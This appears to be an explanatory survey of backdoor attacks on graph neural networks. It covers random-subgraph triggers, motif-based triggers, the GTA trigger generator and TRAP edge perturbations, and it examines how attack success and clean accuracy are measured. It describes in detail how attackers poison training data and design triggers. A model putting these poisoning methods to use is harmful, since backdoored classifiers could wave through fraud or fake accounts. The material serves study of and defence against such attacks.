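# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, from random-subgraph triggers to one-to-all and all-to-all label targets

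## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network, and how is it measured?

In a backdoor attack on a graph neural network, an attacker tampers with some of the training data so that the trained model classifies ordinary inputs correctly but outputs a label of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger is usually a small subgraph, a handful of nodes connected in a specific way.

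Graph neural networks (GNNs) are models for data structured as a network, such as molecules, social networks, payment records and citations. Some are used in security, which gives attackers a motive. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fake user who wants a classifier to treat the account as genuine. Researchers have studied backdoors in GNNs since about 2020, almost entirely through controlled experiments on public benchmark graphs.

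### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For a graph of n nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Most datasets also include a feature matrix X, in which each row is a list of numbers describing one node. When a dataset has no features, researchers often compute them from the edges, for example by using each node's degree (its number of edges).

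A GNN turns these two tables into a representation of each node by message passing: every node repeatedly collects the current representations of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer k of such a model as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

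where h_v is the representation of node v, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, and the starting value is the node's own row of X. Architectures differ mainly in the two functions. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the node with its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix W of learned weights, and sets negative values to zero.

Suppose a node has a single feature with value 1, its two neighbours have values 2 and 3, and W is 1. One GCN step gives the node the mean of the three values, which is 2. If an attacker attaches an extra node with value 10 to it, the same step gives 4. The next step also changes the two neighbours, because they average in the altered value. After k layers, a node's representation depends only on what is within k edges of it, so a trigger can affect only nodes within that distance.

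To label a whole graph the model needs one more operation, the readout, which pools the final node representations into a single vector, for instance by adding them up:

$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\left(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\right)$$

A classifier then maps h_G to a label.

Some patterns in a graph cannot affect the classifier's output. If every node has the same feature and the model averages features, all nodes end up with the same representation regardless of the edges, so an attacker who only rewires the graph changes nothing that the model computes. Using degree as the feature removes this problem, since rewiring usually changes degrees. Adding instead of averaging also partly removes it, as in the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed to distinguish as many graphs as message passing can.

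### Labels for graphs and labels for nodes

A graph classifier takes a whole graph as input and outputs one label for it. The Bitcoin dataset that Zhang and colleagues used in their attack has 658 graphs, with 11.5 nodes on average. Each graph contains one transaction and the transactions that exchanged Bitcoin with it, and is labeled illicit or licit.

In node classification, the model labels individual nodes, typically within one large graph. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 nodes in 40 classes.

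How an attacker attaches a trigger depends on the task. For graph classification, Zhang and colleagues pick as many existing nodes as the trigger has and replace the connections among them with the trigger's, without adding any nodes. For node classification, Dai and colleagues link a few new nodes to the node they want misclassified. On a social network, this would mean connecting some fake accounts to a user.

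The task also affects testing. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent from the graph that the attacker poisons, as when new users join a network after training. Dai and colleagues simulate this by removing 20% of the nodes before the attack. They test the attack on half of the removed nodes and measure ordinary accuracy on the other half. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also splits its test nodes in half this way. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes but not their labels.

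### How the attacker plants the backdoor

The simplest goal is an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger sends inputs of every class to a single target label, written y_t. (Attacks with several target labels also exist.) Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, describe a procedure that most of the literature follows:

1. The attacker selects some of the training samples, usually at random.
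2. The attacker attaches the trigger to each of them.
3. The attacker changes their labels to y_t. Clean-label attacks leave this step out.
4. The victim trains a model on the mixture of clean and poisoned samples.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker attaches the trigger to a new input and receives y_t.

Writing C for the clean samples, P for the poisoned ones, T for the operation that attaches the trigger and ℓ for the loss on one sample, the victim ends up solving

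$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in C} \ell\left(f_\theta(G_i),\, y_i\right) \;+\; \sum_{i \in P} \ell\left(f_\theta(T(G_i)),\, y_t\right)$$

The victim, who trains the model, doesn't know that the loss has separate terms for clean and poisoned graphs. They see one dataset and minimize one ordinary loss. *BadImplant* (2026), an attack on graph classification, writes this loss as a single average over the union of clean and poisoned graphs.

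Suppose the training set holds 1,000 graphs, 500 with label 0 and 500 with label 1. The attacker wants label 1 and poisons 50 graphs drawn at random. About 25 of those already have label 1, so the attacker changes only about 25 labels. A model that ignores the trigger and classifies every graph by its original content gets those 25 wrong, for a training accuracy of 97.5%. A model that also recognises the trigger gets all 1,000 right. Training therefore favours learning the trigger, and doing so barely increases the clean term of the loss as long as the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean graphs. If the trigger were common among clean graphs with label 0, learning it would reduce the backdoor term but increase the clean term. Zhang and colleagues use random subgraphs as triggers partly for this reason.

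### What the attacker knows and controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker can read and alter training data but does not know the architecture of the victim's model. Dai and colleagues assume this and also limit how many nodes the attacker may poison. This is plausible where outsiders supply the data. Zhang and colleagues mention training graphs crowdsourced from users, and Dai and colleagues note that on social networks many labels for malicious accounts come from user reports.

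An attacker who wants to optimise a trigger needs a model to optimise it against. This is usually a surrogate, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's model. Dai and colleagues use a two-layer GCN as the surrogate, then test the attack on a GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. The attacker hopes that a trigger that works on the surrogate will also work on the victim's model, but only experiments can show whether it does. A fixed random trigger needs no surrogate because it isn't optimised.

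Papers label this level of knowledge inconsistently, so the terms "black-box" and "gray-box" are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "black-box" in its taxonomy of attacks only for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, and "gray-box" for the intermediate cases. By that standard, an attacker who can read the training data is gray-box. Yang and colleagues, however, count an attacker who modifies part of the training set without access to the model's internals as black-box.

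*Graph Backdoor* (2020), by Xi, Pang and colleagues, starts from different assumptions. The attacker tampers with the parameters of a pre-trained GNN and passes it to the victim, who adds a classifier and fine-tunes the result. The attacker knows the GNN completely but not the classifier, and needs only a small sample of data from the victim's task.

Evasion attacks leave the training data alone and alter an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That is a demanding requirement, but the attacker can then reuse the backdoor with little extra effort, because most of the work is done before the victim starts training. Zhang and colleagues note that evasion attacks on graph classifiers, by contrast, need a separately optimised change for each test graph and have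 limited success when the attacker does not know the model.

### Poisoning rate and clean accuracy

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. In the example it is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, which is also the default in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Papers calculate this share differently. *BadImplant* applies its rate to the training graphs of one class at a time, so 5% of a 500-graph class would be 25 graphs. Dai and colleagues report a number of nodes instead of a rate, 160 for OGB-arxiv. That is about 0.1% of all the nodes in the dataset, but about 1% of the nodes with training labels, which make up roughly a tenth of the total. Both percentages are correct, but the smaller one makes the attack seem to need much less poisoned data.

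Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The clean accuracy drop, which *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) defines as

$$\text{CAD} = \text{ACC}_{\text{clean model}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{backdoored model}}$$

compares a model trained on untouched data with the backdoored one, both on clean inputs. Attackers want it near zero, because a victim who checks the model on a clean validation set may refuse to deploy one that performs badly. For the random-subgraph attack of Zhang and colleagues the drop was 3 percentage points on Bitcoin, 2 on Twitter (a fake-account dataset) and 3 on COLLAB (research collaborations in three fields of physics). The Bitcoin test set has 220 graphs, so 3 points there amount to about seven graphs. A drop can also come out negative: on Cora, a small citation network, Dai and colleagues measured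 83.1% for models trained on the clean graph and 84.1% for models backdoored with a random-subgraph attack. Differences of a point or so are best read as noise.

Zhang and colleagues measure both models on clean inputs, calling the untampered model's accuracy "clean accuracy" and the tampered model's "backdoor accuracy". Most later papers use "clean accuracy" for the tampered model's accuracy on clean inputs.

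### Attack success rate, and which inputs to count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. In an all-to-one attack this runs into a difficulty: some test inputs belong to the target class already, and a model that gives them the target label is simply right. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) handles this by computing the rate over D_nt, the test inputs whose true class is not the target:

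$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{nt} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|}$$

Zhang and colleagues do the same, putting triggers only into test graphs whose true label is not the target.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the test set in the example above has 400 graphs, 200 per class, and we attach the trigger to all of them. The backdoored model assigns label 1 to 150 of the graphs whose true label is 0 and to 190 of those whose true label is 1. Suppose also that an unpoisoned model would classify all the label-0 graphs correctly.

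| Counting rule | Successes | Divided by | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only inputs outside the target class | 150 | 200 | 75% |
| All triggered inputs | 150 + 190 | 400 | 85% |
| Successes outside the target class, over the whole test set | 150 | 400 | 37.5% |

The last rule comes from outside the graph literature, from *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024). With two equal classes it caps even a flawless attack at 50%. Counting all triggered inputs errs in the other direction. If π is the share of test inputs in the target class and ρ the share of those that keep their label with the trigger attached, then

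$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR} + \pi\rho$$

A perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 50% on the example, since π is one half and ρ is 1. With 40 equal classes, π falls to 2.5%, and the 75% in the table would rise only to 75.5%. The problem therefore arises mostly in datasets with few classes or a very common target class, and the standard graph-classification benchmarks include both. In COLLAB, 794 of the 1,660 test graphs have the target label used by Zhang and colleagues. Their reported ASR of 75% could have reached 87% if they had counted those graphs and all of them had kept their label.

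Other papers are less clear about whether ASR excludes samples already in the target class. Xi and colleagues define ASR as successful trials divided by total trials, though they target the smallest class, which limits any inflation. Dai and colleagues attack half of the held-out nodes, and their description of that protocol doesn't mention excluding nodes already in the target class. A ten-point difference in ASR between two papers may come from which samples they count.

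Even the stricter rule does not start from zero, because classifiers make mistakes without any help. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly, by putting the trigger into the training graphs only, into the test graphs only, into both, or into neither:

| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
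| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both (the actual attack) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Without any attack, the classifier already labeled 40% of the illicit Bitcoin transactions as licit. On COLLAB, a model trained without the trigger predicted the target label 52% of the time when the trigger was added to test graphs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger making the classifier less accurate, and to its errors tending toward the label with the most training graphs. The fairest baseline for the attack is therefore the "test graphs only" row. Compared with that baseline, poisoning added 58 percentage points on Twitter, but only 27 on Bitcoin and 23 on COLLAB.

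## How does a fixed random subgraph work as a trigger?

The success rates of 75 to 82% on Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB come from an attack that Zhang and colleagues released as a preprint in 2020. Yang and colleagues list it as one of the field's two seminal papers. The attacker draws one small subgraph at random and inserts it into every poisoned training graph, and later into every test graph that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The subgraph isn't optimised, so the attacker only has to choose four settings.

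### The four settings

The trigger size t is the number of nodes in the subgraph. The trigger density ρ is the share of node pairs that have an edge between them. A subgraph with t nodes has t(t−1)/2 pairs, so with e edges

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

The synthesis method is the procedure for generating a subgraph with a given size and density. Poisoning intensity is another name for the poisoning rate, the fraction of all training graphs that are poisoned.

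Graphs in the three datasets differ a lot in size, so Zhang and colleagues set t to 20% of the average number of nodes and round up. Their default density is 0.8 and their default intensity 5%. Those defaults imply the following triggers:

| Dataset | Average nodes | Average density | Trigger nodes | Node pairs in trigger | Expected edges | Poisoned graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 11.5 | 0.34 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | about 22 |
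| Twitter | 63.1 | 0.52 | 13 | 78 | 62.4 | about 49 |
| COLLAB | 73.5 | 0.51 | 15 | 105 | 84 | about 166 |

### Drawing the subgraph

Zhang and colleagues reject the obvious trigger, a complete subgraph (one in which every pair of nodes has an edge), because a defender could search the data for complete subgraphs. If clean graphs rarely contain one of the trigger's size, each one the defender finds is probably a trigger.

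The attacker instead uses the Erdős–Rényi (ER) model, which independently adds an edge between each pair of nodes with probability p. Setting p equal to the target density ρ gives that density on average, though any single draw may be denser or sparser. If a draw has no edges, the attacker draws again.

A randomly generated trigger is less likely to be a complete subgraph when it has more nodes. Each pair of nodes is connected independently with probability ρ, so the probability that every pair is connected is ρ raised to the number of pairs. With ρ = 0.8, this is about 3 in 100 million for the 13-node Twitter trigger. For the three-node Bitcoin trigger, it is 0.8³, so about 51% of draws would produce a triangle, which is the complete subgraph on three nodes.

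To check whether a defender could find the triggers anyway, Zhang and colleagues ran a dense-subgraph detector on the triggered graphs and told it the trigger's size. What it picked out matched the trigger in 13% of cases on Bitcoin, 5% on Twitter and 2% on COLLAB. Deleting the edges it flagged did more harm to the classifier than to the attack. On Twitter, accuracy on clean graphs fell from 69% to 58%, while ASR only went from 82% to 77%. (They also adapted a certified defence, which helps against small triggers and much less against large ones.)

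Zhang and colleagues also tried two random-graph models that imitate real networks more closely. The small-world model starts with a ring in which each node has edges to its nearest neighbours, then moves one end of each edge to a random node with some probability, here 0.8. Preferential attachment starts with k isolated nodes and adds the remaining t−k one at a time, linking each to k existing nodes, with a preference for those that already have many edges. Preferential attachment makes k(t−k) edges, which can't exceed t²/4, so its density can't exceed t/(2(t−1)). For 13 nodes the maximum is about 0.54, which rules out the default density of 0.8, so the comparison used 0.4.

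ER triggers had the highest success rates on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other two models produce subgraphs that look too much like parts of clean graphs, which makes them harder to associate with the target label. This explanation is plausible for preferential attachment but less convincing for the small-world triggers, because moving four of every five edges leaves little of the original ring.

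### Injection by replacement

To inject the trigger, the attacker picks t nodes of the graph uniformly at random, matches them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. Edges between the chosen nodes and the rest of the graph stay the same.

With t = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the trigger has six node pairs and an expected 4.8 edges. The most likely draw has five edges (39%), followed by the complete subgraph with six (26%) and draws with four (25%). Suppose the draw has five edges, with the missing edge between trigger nodes 2 and 4. The attacker picks four nodes that originally form a chain A–B–C–D, and the random matching assigns A to 2, B to 4, C to 1 and D to 3.

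| Pair in the graph | Pair in the trigger | Edge before | Edge after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2–4 | yes | no | lost |
| A–C | 2–1 | no | yes | added |
| A–D | 2–3 | no | yes | added |
| B–C | 4–1 | yes | yes | kept |
| B–D | 4–3 | no | yes | added |
| C–D | 1–3 | yes | yes | kept |

The graph loses A–B and gains three edges. Another matching could have removed B–C or C–D instead, or no edge at all, because the trigger's one missing edge is equally likely to fall on any of the six node pairs, and only three of those pairs were already connected.

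All three datasets use a node's degree as its only feature, so the replacement changes features as well as edges. Here D's degree rises by two, and A's and C's each rise by one. B loses one edge and gains another, so its feature stays the same even though its neighbours change.

In a graph of density d, a random pair has an edge with probability d, so the expected losses and gains are

$$\text{lost} = \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\, d\,(1-\rho), \qquad \text{added} = \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,(1-d)\,\rho$$

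In a Twitter graph of average size and density, overwriting removes about 8 edges and adds about 30, among some 1,950 node pairs. A trigger sparser than the graph removes more edges than it adds. If a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, Zhang and colleagues replace the whole graph with the trigger. *BadImplant* avoids overwriting on the grounds that it distorts the clean graph.

### What changes the success rate

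The attack success rate (ASR) rises with trigger size, trigger density and poisoning intensity on all three datasets, while accuracy on clean graphs stays close to that of an unpoisoned model. On Twitter, raising the trigger size from 20% to 30% of the average graph increased ASR from 82% to 90%, and the gap in clean accuracy at the larger size was only about 3 points. The victim model's architecture made little difference. ASR on Twitter was 82% for GIN, the model used in the other experiments, 81% for SAGPool and 84% for HGP-SL. SAGPool and HGP-SL pool nodes in stages before classifying the graph.

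In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew a fresh ER subgraph for every poisoned training graph and every test graph, instead of reusing one. ASR on Twitter was 81%, against 82% with the fixed trigger. They suggest that the fresh triggers are structurally similar, perhaps even isomorphic (identical apart from the names of the nodes). Two independent draws would often be isomorphic if they had three nodes, but these triggers have 13 nodes and around 62 edges, so they will almost never be. It seems more likely that the model learned to react to an unusually dense part of the graph, in which case the exact subgraph hardly matters.

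Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of density by deleting edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density between 0.1 and 0.5, then attacking them with a trigger of density 0.3. The attack's success rate tended to fall as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped at exactly 0.3, where the graphs matched the trigger's density. At that density, inserting the trigger leaves the number of edges among the chosen nodes unchanged on average, so the model can recognize the trigger only by how those edges are arranged.

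Placement had an effect on Twitter and almost none elsewhere:

| Where the trigger goes | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| Highest-degree nodes | 78% | 68% | 76% |
| Lowest-degree nodes | 83% | 55% | 74% |
| Most densely connected nodes | 82% | 28% | 76% |

The 28% is barely above the 24% that an unpoisoned model gives when the trigger is added at test time. This is probably because the densest 13 nodes of a Twitter graph already have edges between most of their pairs, so a trigger of density 0.8 changes little or even reduces the number of edges. Zhang and colleagues chose random placement because it was the most stable.

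### Does a random trigger need to be rare?

Zhang and colleagues relied on random subgraphs being rare in clean graphs, but they did not count how often their triggers occurred in the data. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) made such a count using motifs, which are small patterns that recur in a type of network more often than chance would predict. They measured how often each of the eight connected patterns with three or four nodes occurs in the graphs of each class, then used each one as a trigger at random positions.

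In NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds, five of the eight patterns never occur: the triangle and the four-node patterns that contain a ring. All five worked better as triggers than the three that do occur. On DBLP_v1, a set of graphs built from computer science publications, the best trigger against a GCN was a common pattern, with an ASR of 67%. It appears about 33 times per graph in the target class and 9 times in the other class. Some of that success may not depend on a backdoor, since adding a pattern typical of the target class could also change the predictions of a model trained on clean data.

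Zheng and colleagues conclude from these results that an attacker should first prefer a pattern that doesn't occur in the data, then one that is more common in the target class than elsewhere, then one with more edges. The attacker doesn't need much data to apply these rules, because pattern counts from 5% of each dataset were close to those from all of it. On NCI1 the rules lead to the complete four-node subgraph, the kind of trigger that Zhang and colleagues had rejected as too easy to find.

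The full attack also chooses where the trigger goes. It shortlists the nodes with the highest degree, removes each in turn, and places the trigger on those whose removal most changes a surrogate model's output. Zheng and colleagues train the surrogate on the target model's confidence scores, so their attacker, unlike Zhang and colleagues', has to query the target model many times.

One of their baselines uses the chosen pattern but places it at random. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the placement. The figures below are ASRs averaged over three architectures (GCN, SAGPool and GIN), with triggers of at most four nodes and 10% of the training data poisoned:

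| Dataset | ER trigger, random placement | Chosen pattern, random placement | Chosen pattern, chosen placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 59.1% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| AIDS | 60.7% | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| NCI1 | 69.1% | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| DBLP_v1 | 36.1% | 57.5% | 69.5% |
| Average | 56.3% | 76.8% | 84.6% |

Choosing the pattern raises the attack success rate by about 20 points, and choosing the placement adds another 8. The random trigger's success rate varies widely, from 95% for GIN on AIDS to 14% for GCN on DBLP_v1. A GCN trained on clean DBLP_v1 data misclassifies about 20% of graphs, so the random trigger achieved no more there than ordinary errors would. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by similar amounts with both methods, on average 3.2 points with the random trigger and 2.7 with the full attack.

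The comparison supports the idea that rare patterns make good triggers, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues used a density of 0.8 for this baseline. At that density, a four-node ER draw has four or more edges 90% of the time, and any four-node graph with that many edges contains a ring. On NCI1, most such draws would therefore be patterns that never occur in the data, yet the random trigger trails the chosen one by 25 points. The number of edges may explain part of the gap.

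We can also learn little about larger triggers from the comparison. On PROTEINS, whose graphs average 39 nodes, Zhang and colleagues' default would be an eight-node trigger, twice the largest size Zheng and colleagues allow. The number of possible shapes grows very quickly with trigger size, so a single unlucky draw should matter less for larger triggers.

Zheng and colleagues also trained models with one trigger pattern and activated the backdoor with another. On PROTEINS, a model trained with one four-node pattern had an ASR of 63% when tested with that pattern and 72% when tested with the complete four-node subgraph, which contains it. On AIDS, a model trained with triangles had an ASR of about 84% whether the trigger was a triangle or another closed-loop pattern. Like the earlier finding that fresh random triggers work as well as a fixed one, these results indicate that the model learns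 something less specific than a particular shape.

### What a fixed trigger cannot do

A fixed trigger is not adapted to the graph it is inserted into. If the chosen nodes are already connected in much the same way as the trigger, inserting it changes little, as the densest nodes of the Twitter graphs suggest. Xi and colleagues' attack, from the same period, addresses this by generating a different trigger for each input.

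Zhang and colleagues' trigger also specifies only edges. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, criticise it for ignoring node features. This hardly matters when degree is the only feature, since edges determine degree. But when features come from elsewhere, such as the words in a paper, overwriting edges leaves them unchanged, and the trigger may have little effect on a classifier that relies mostly on features.

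The problem is worse in node classification. Suppose a paper in a citation network has eight neighbours, and the attacker links one trigger node to it. A GCN layer that takes a plain average now combines the features of ten nodes (the paper, its eight neighbours and the trigger node), so the trigger node contributes a tenth of the result. It can change the prediction only if its features are extreme or carefully aimed at the target class, which random features are not.

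Dai and colleagues adapted the attack to node classification, using a three-node Erdős–Rényi (ER) trigger with features copied from random nodes. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 35% on Cora, 30% on Pubmed, under 1% on OGB-arxiv and zero on Flickr, whereas Xi and colleagues' optimised triggers reached 75 to 90%. Later papers usually call this adapted version SBA, and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) still used it as a baseline. Its low scores are weak evidence about the original attack, which targeted whole graphs and had no features to set.

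*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) attributes the low success rates to the randomness of the trigger, but the amount of poisoning also matters. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the random trigger and three optimised attacks on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr. They defined the attacker's budget as the number of added nodes and edges relative to those in the training set. As the budget grew from 1% to 10%, the average ASR of the five attacks rose from 66% to 93%. The two random triggers must have averaged at least 82% at the 10% budget, even if the three optimised attacks all reached 100%.

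A trigger that ignores the input tends to keep working when the network changes after the attacker has prepared it. Chen and colleagues imitated such changes on graphs with several types of node by adding noise to the features of the test nodes and their neighbours. Most of the attacks that fit their triggers to the input lost much of their success, while the random-subgraph attacks usually lost only a little.

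## What does optimising the trigger add?

*Graph Backdoor*, by Xi and colleagues (preprint 2020, USENIX Security 2021), introduces the graph trojaning attack (GTA), which replaces the random subgraph with one that a second neural network generates for each input. This network, the trigger generator, takes in a graph and outputs a small subgraph with edges and node features.

### Training the trigger and the model together

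The best trigger depends on the model it has to fool, but the model depends on the trigger too, because its training data contain it. Xi and colleagues write this as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint on another:

$$\min_{\omega}\; L_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta^*(\omega),\, \omega\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \omega)$$

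Here ω stands for the generator's parameters and θ for the GNN's. The inner problem, on the right, is to train the GNN with a given generator's triggers. The outer problem is to find the generator whose triggers work best on the resulting GNN.

The victim will add a classifier that the attacker has never seen, so the attacker can't optimise the classifier's output. GTA instead optimises the embeddings, which are the vectors that the GNN passes to the classifier. It aims to give triggered graphs embeddings close to those of clean graphs in the target class, while keeping the embeddings of clean graphs roughly as the original GNN produced them. It measures closeness by L2 (straight-line) distance.

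Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the GNN to convergence after every change to the generator. With 1,000 generator updates and 200 epochs (passes over the training data) per retraining, that takes 200,000 epochs. The exact gradient also takes a lot of computation, because θ* depends on ω through every step of training. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee the best trigger, since neural network losses aren't convex and gradient descent can settle in a local minimum.

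Xi and colleagues settle for an approximation that alternates between the two problems:

1. Attach the generator's current triggers to training graphs outside the target class.
2. Hold the generator fixed and train the GNN for a few steps.
3. Hold the GNN fixed and adjust the generator to lower the attack loss.
4. Go back to step 1.

With five epochs of GNN training per generator update, the example above needs 5,000 epochs instead of 200,000. Step 3 also includes a small correction. The attacker computes the attack loss on a copy of the GNN that has taken one more training step, of size ξ:

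$$\nabla_\omega\, L_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta - \xi\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \omega),\; \omega\right)$$

The gradient then partly accounts for how the GNN will respond to the new trigger. One step only roughly approximates a full training run, so errors build up, and Xi and colleagues occasionally retrain the GNN in full to correct them.

Later attacks have kept this scheme. *HeteroHBA* (2025) applies it to graphs with several types of node. UGBA (by Dai and colleagues) and the later DPGBA add terms that make the trigger less noticeable.

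### How the generator designs a trigger

The generator first encodes the graph with an attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Every node i gets a vector z_i that reflects its own features and its surroundings. For the nodes that the trigger will replace, the generator then computes edges and features:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(W_c z_i,\, W_c z_j) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{x}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

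W_c, W_f and b_f are learned parameters and σ is a nonlinear function. Suppose W_c maps three nodes to (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine is 0.8 for nodes 1 and 2, 0.6 for nodes 2 and 3, and 0 for nodes 1 and 3. Only the first two exceed 0.5, so the trigger is a chain. In another graph the third node might map to (0.6, 0.8). All three cosines would then exceed 0.5, and the same generator would output a triangle.

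The threshold of 0.5 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't learn through it directly. The usual remedy is to apply the threshold when producing the trigger and ignore it when computing the gradient. (Training one generator for several target labels raises separate problems.)

GTA also chooses where to put the trigger. To change few edges, it searches the graph for a subgraph of the same size whose edges most resemble the trigger's, and replaces it. The search matches one node at a time and backtracks when a partial match can't beat the best match so far. The trigger depends on which nodes it replaces, and the choice of nodes depends on the trigger, so GTA starts from a provisional position and finds the two in turn. This placement method would work poorly for a random subgraph, but it works for GTA because its triggers include node features as well as edges.

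### A case where a fixed trigger fails

In a simple example, a one-layer GCN averages a node's single feature with those of its neighbours. Clean nodes belong to the target class if this average is between 4 and 6, to a second class if it is below 4, and to a third if it is above 6. The attacker links one trigger node, with feature value x, to each node they want misclassified.

Node A has value 1 and a single neighbour with value 2. With the trigger attached, its average is (3 + x)/3, which falls in the target range if x is between 9 and 15. Node B has value 6 and a single neighbour with value 7. Its average is (13 + x)/3, so x must be between −1 and 5 to reach the same range.

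No single trigger value works for both A and B. A fixed trigger with x = 10 moves A's average to 4.3, inside the range, and B's to 7.7, outside it. Poisoning the training data doesn't help, because the model classifies nodes only by their average, and clean nodes with an average of 7.7 belong to the third class. Learning to assign 7.7 to the target class would therefore reduce clean accuracy. A generator with access to the neighbourhood can output 12 for A and 2 for B, bringing both averages to 5.

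The example deliberately puts the fixed trigger at a disadvantage. If the nodes had a second feature that was zero in all the clean data, a fixed trigger could set it to a large value and mark A and B equally well. Whether adaptation helps in practice depends on how many patterns are absent from the clean data and so available to a fixed trigger.

### How much does GTA gain?

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two attacks that optimise a single trigger for all inputs. One uses a complete subgraph and optimises a feature vector that all its nodes share. The other also optimises the edges and gives each node its own features. GTA had the highest success rates overall. Because all three attacks optimise their triggers, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of adapting the trigger to each input.

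They also tested whether the backdoor transfers to an unknown classifier, using GNNs pre-trained on one set of molecules and then applied to another. Other researchers had pre-trained some of these GNNs on ChEMBL, a large database of bioactive molecules. The backdoor carried over, and clean accuracy fell only slightly. A loss that works on embeddings should have this effect, because if triggered molecules have nearly the same embeddings as clean molecules of the target class, most classifiers that get the clean ones right will give the triggered ones the same label.

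Dong and colleagues later ran GTA against the random subgraph of Zhang and colleagues, and against a version of GTA that optimises only the trigger's edges. The attacker had access to 1% of each dataset. The figures below are success rates averaged over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE:

| Dataset | Random subgraph | GTA, edges only | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.0% | 53.3% | 99.0% |
| PROTEINS_full | 98.2% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
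| Fingerprint | 95.6% | 83.5% | 98.8% |

GTA reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But optimisation added almost nothing to the success rate here, since the random trigger's success rate was already close to 100%. Dong and colleagues attached triggers to a quarter of the test graphs. For PROTEINS_full that is 56 graphs, so each graph accounts for 1.8 points of the success rate.

They attribute the low scores of the edges-only version to edges being an inadequate trigger. That is hard to reconcile with the first column, since the random subgraph also changes only edges and does far better. A difference in trigger size or implementation seems a more likely cause.

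The gain is much clearer in node classification. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on Cora, CiteSeer (another small citation network) and Flickr, GTA reached 94 to 100% attack success while lowering clean accuracy by 0.2 to 3.5 points. The random triggers in Dai and colleagues' experiments had reached at most 35%.

### TRAP and the unknown architecture

GTA's attacker tampers with the GNN itself. In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022) introduced TRAP, which was designed to need access only to the training data and to work whatever architecture the victim picks. TRAP uses a surrogate model to choose a few edges to add or delete in each graph, rather than inserting a trigger subgraph.

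The attacker trains a GCN on clean data, then treats each entry a_uv of a graph's adjacency matrix as if it could vary continuously and computes the gradient of the loss for the target label. Every pair of nodes gets a score:

$$S(u,v) = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a_{uv}} \cdot (2a_{uv} - 1)$$

The score equals the gradient for an existing edge and the negative of the gradient for a missing one. A positive score therefore means that deleting the existing edge or adding the missing one should lower the loss. A missing edge with gradient −0.3 scores 0.3, so it takes priority over an existing edge with gradient 0.2. By default, the attacker makes the five changes with the highest scores and relabels the graph.

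The attacker trains the surrogate only once, on clean data, and so never optimises the edge changes against a model that has learned from them. This makes TRAP simpler than GTA's alternating scheme, and TRAP's triggers very similar to the perturbations used in ordinary evasion attacks.

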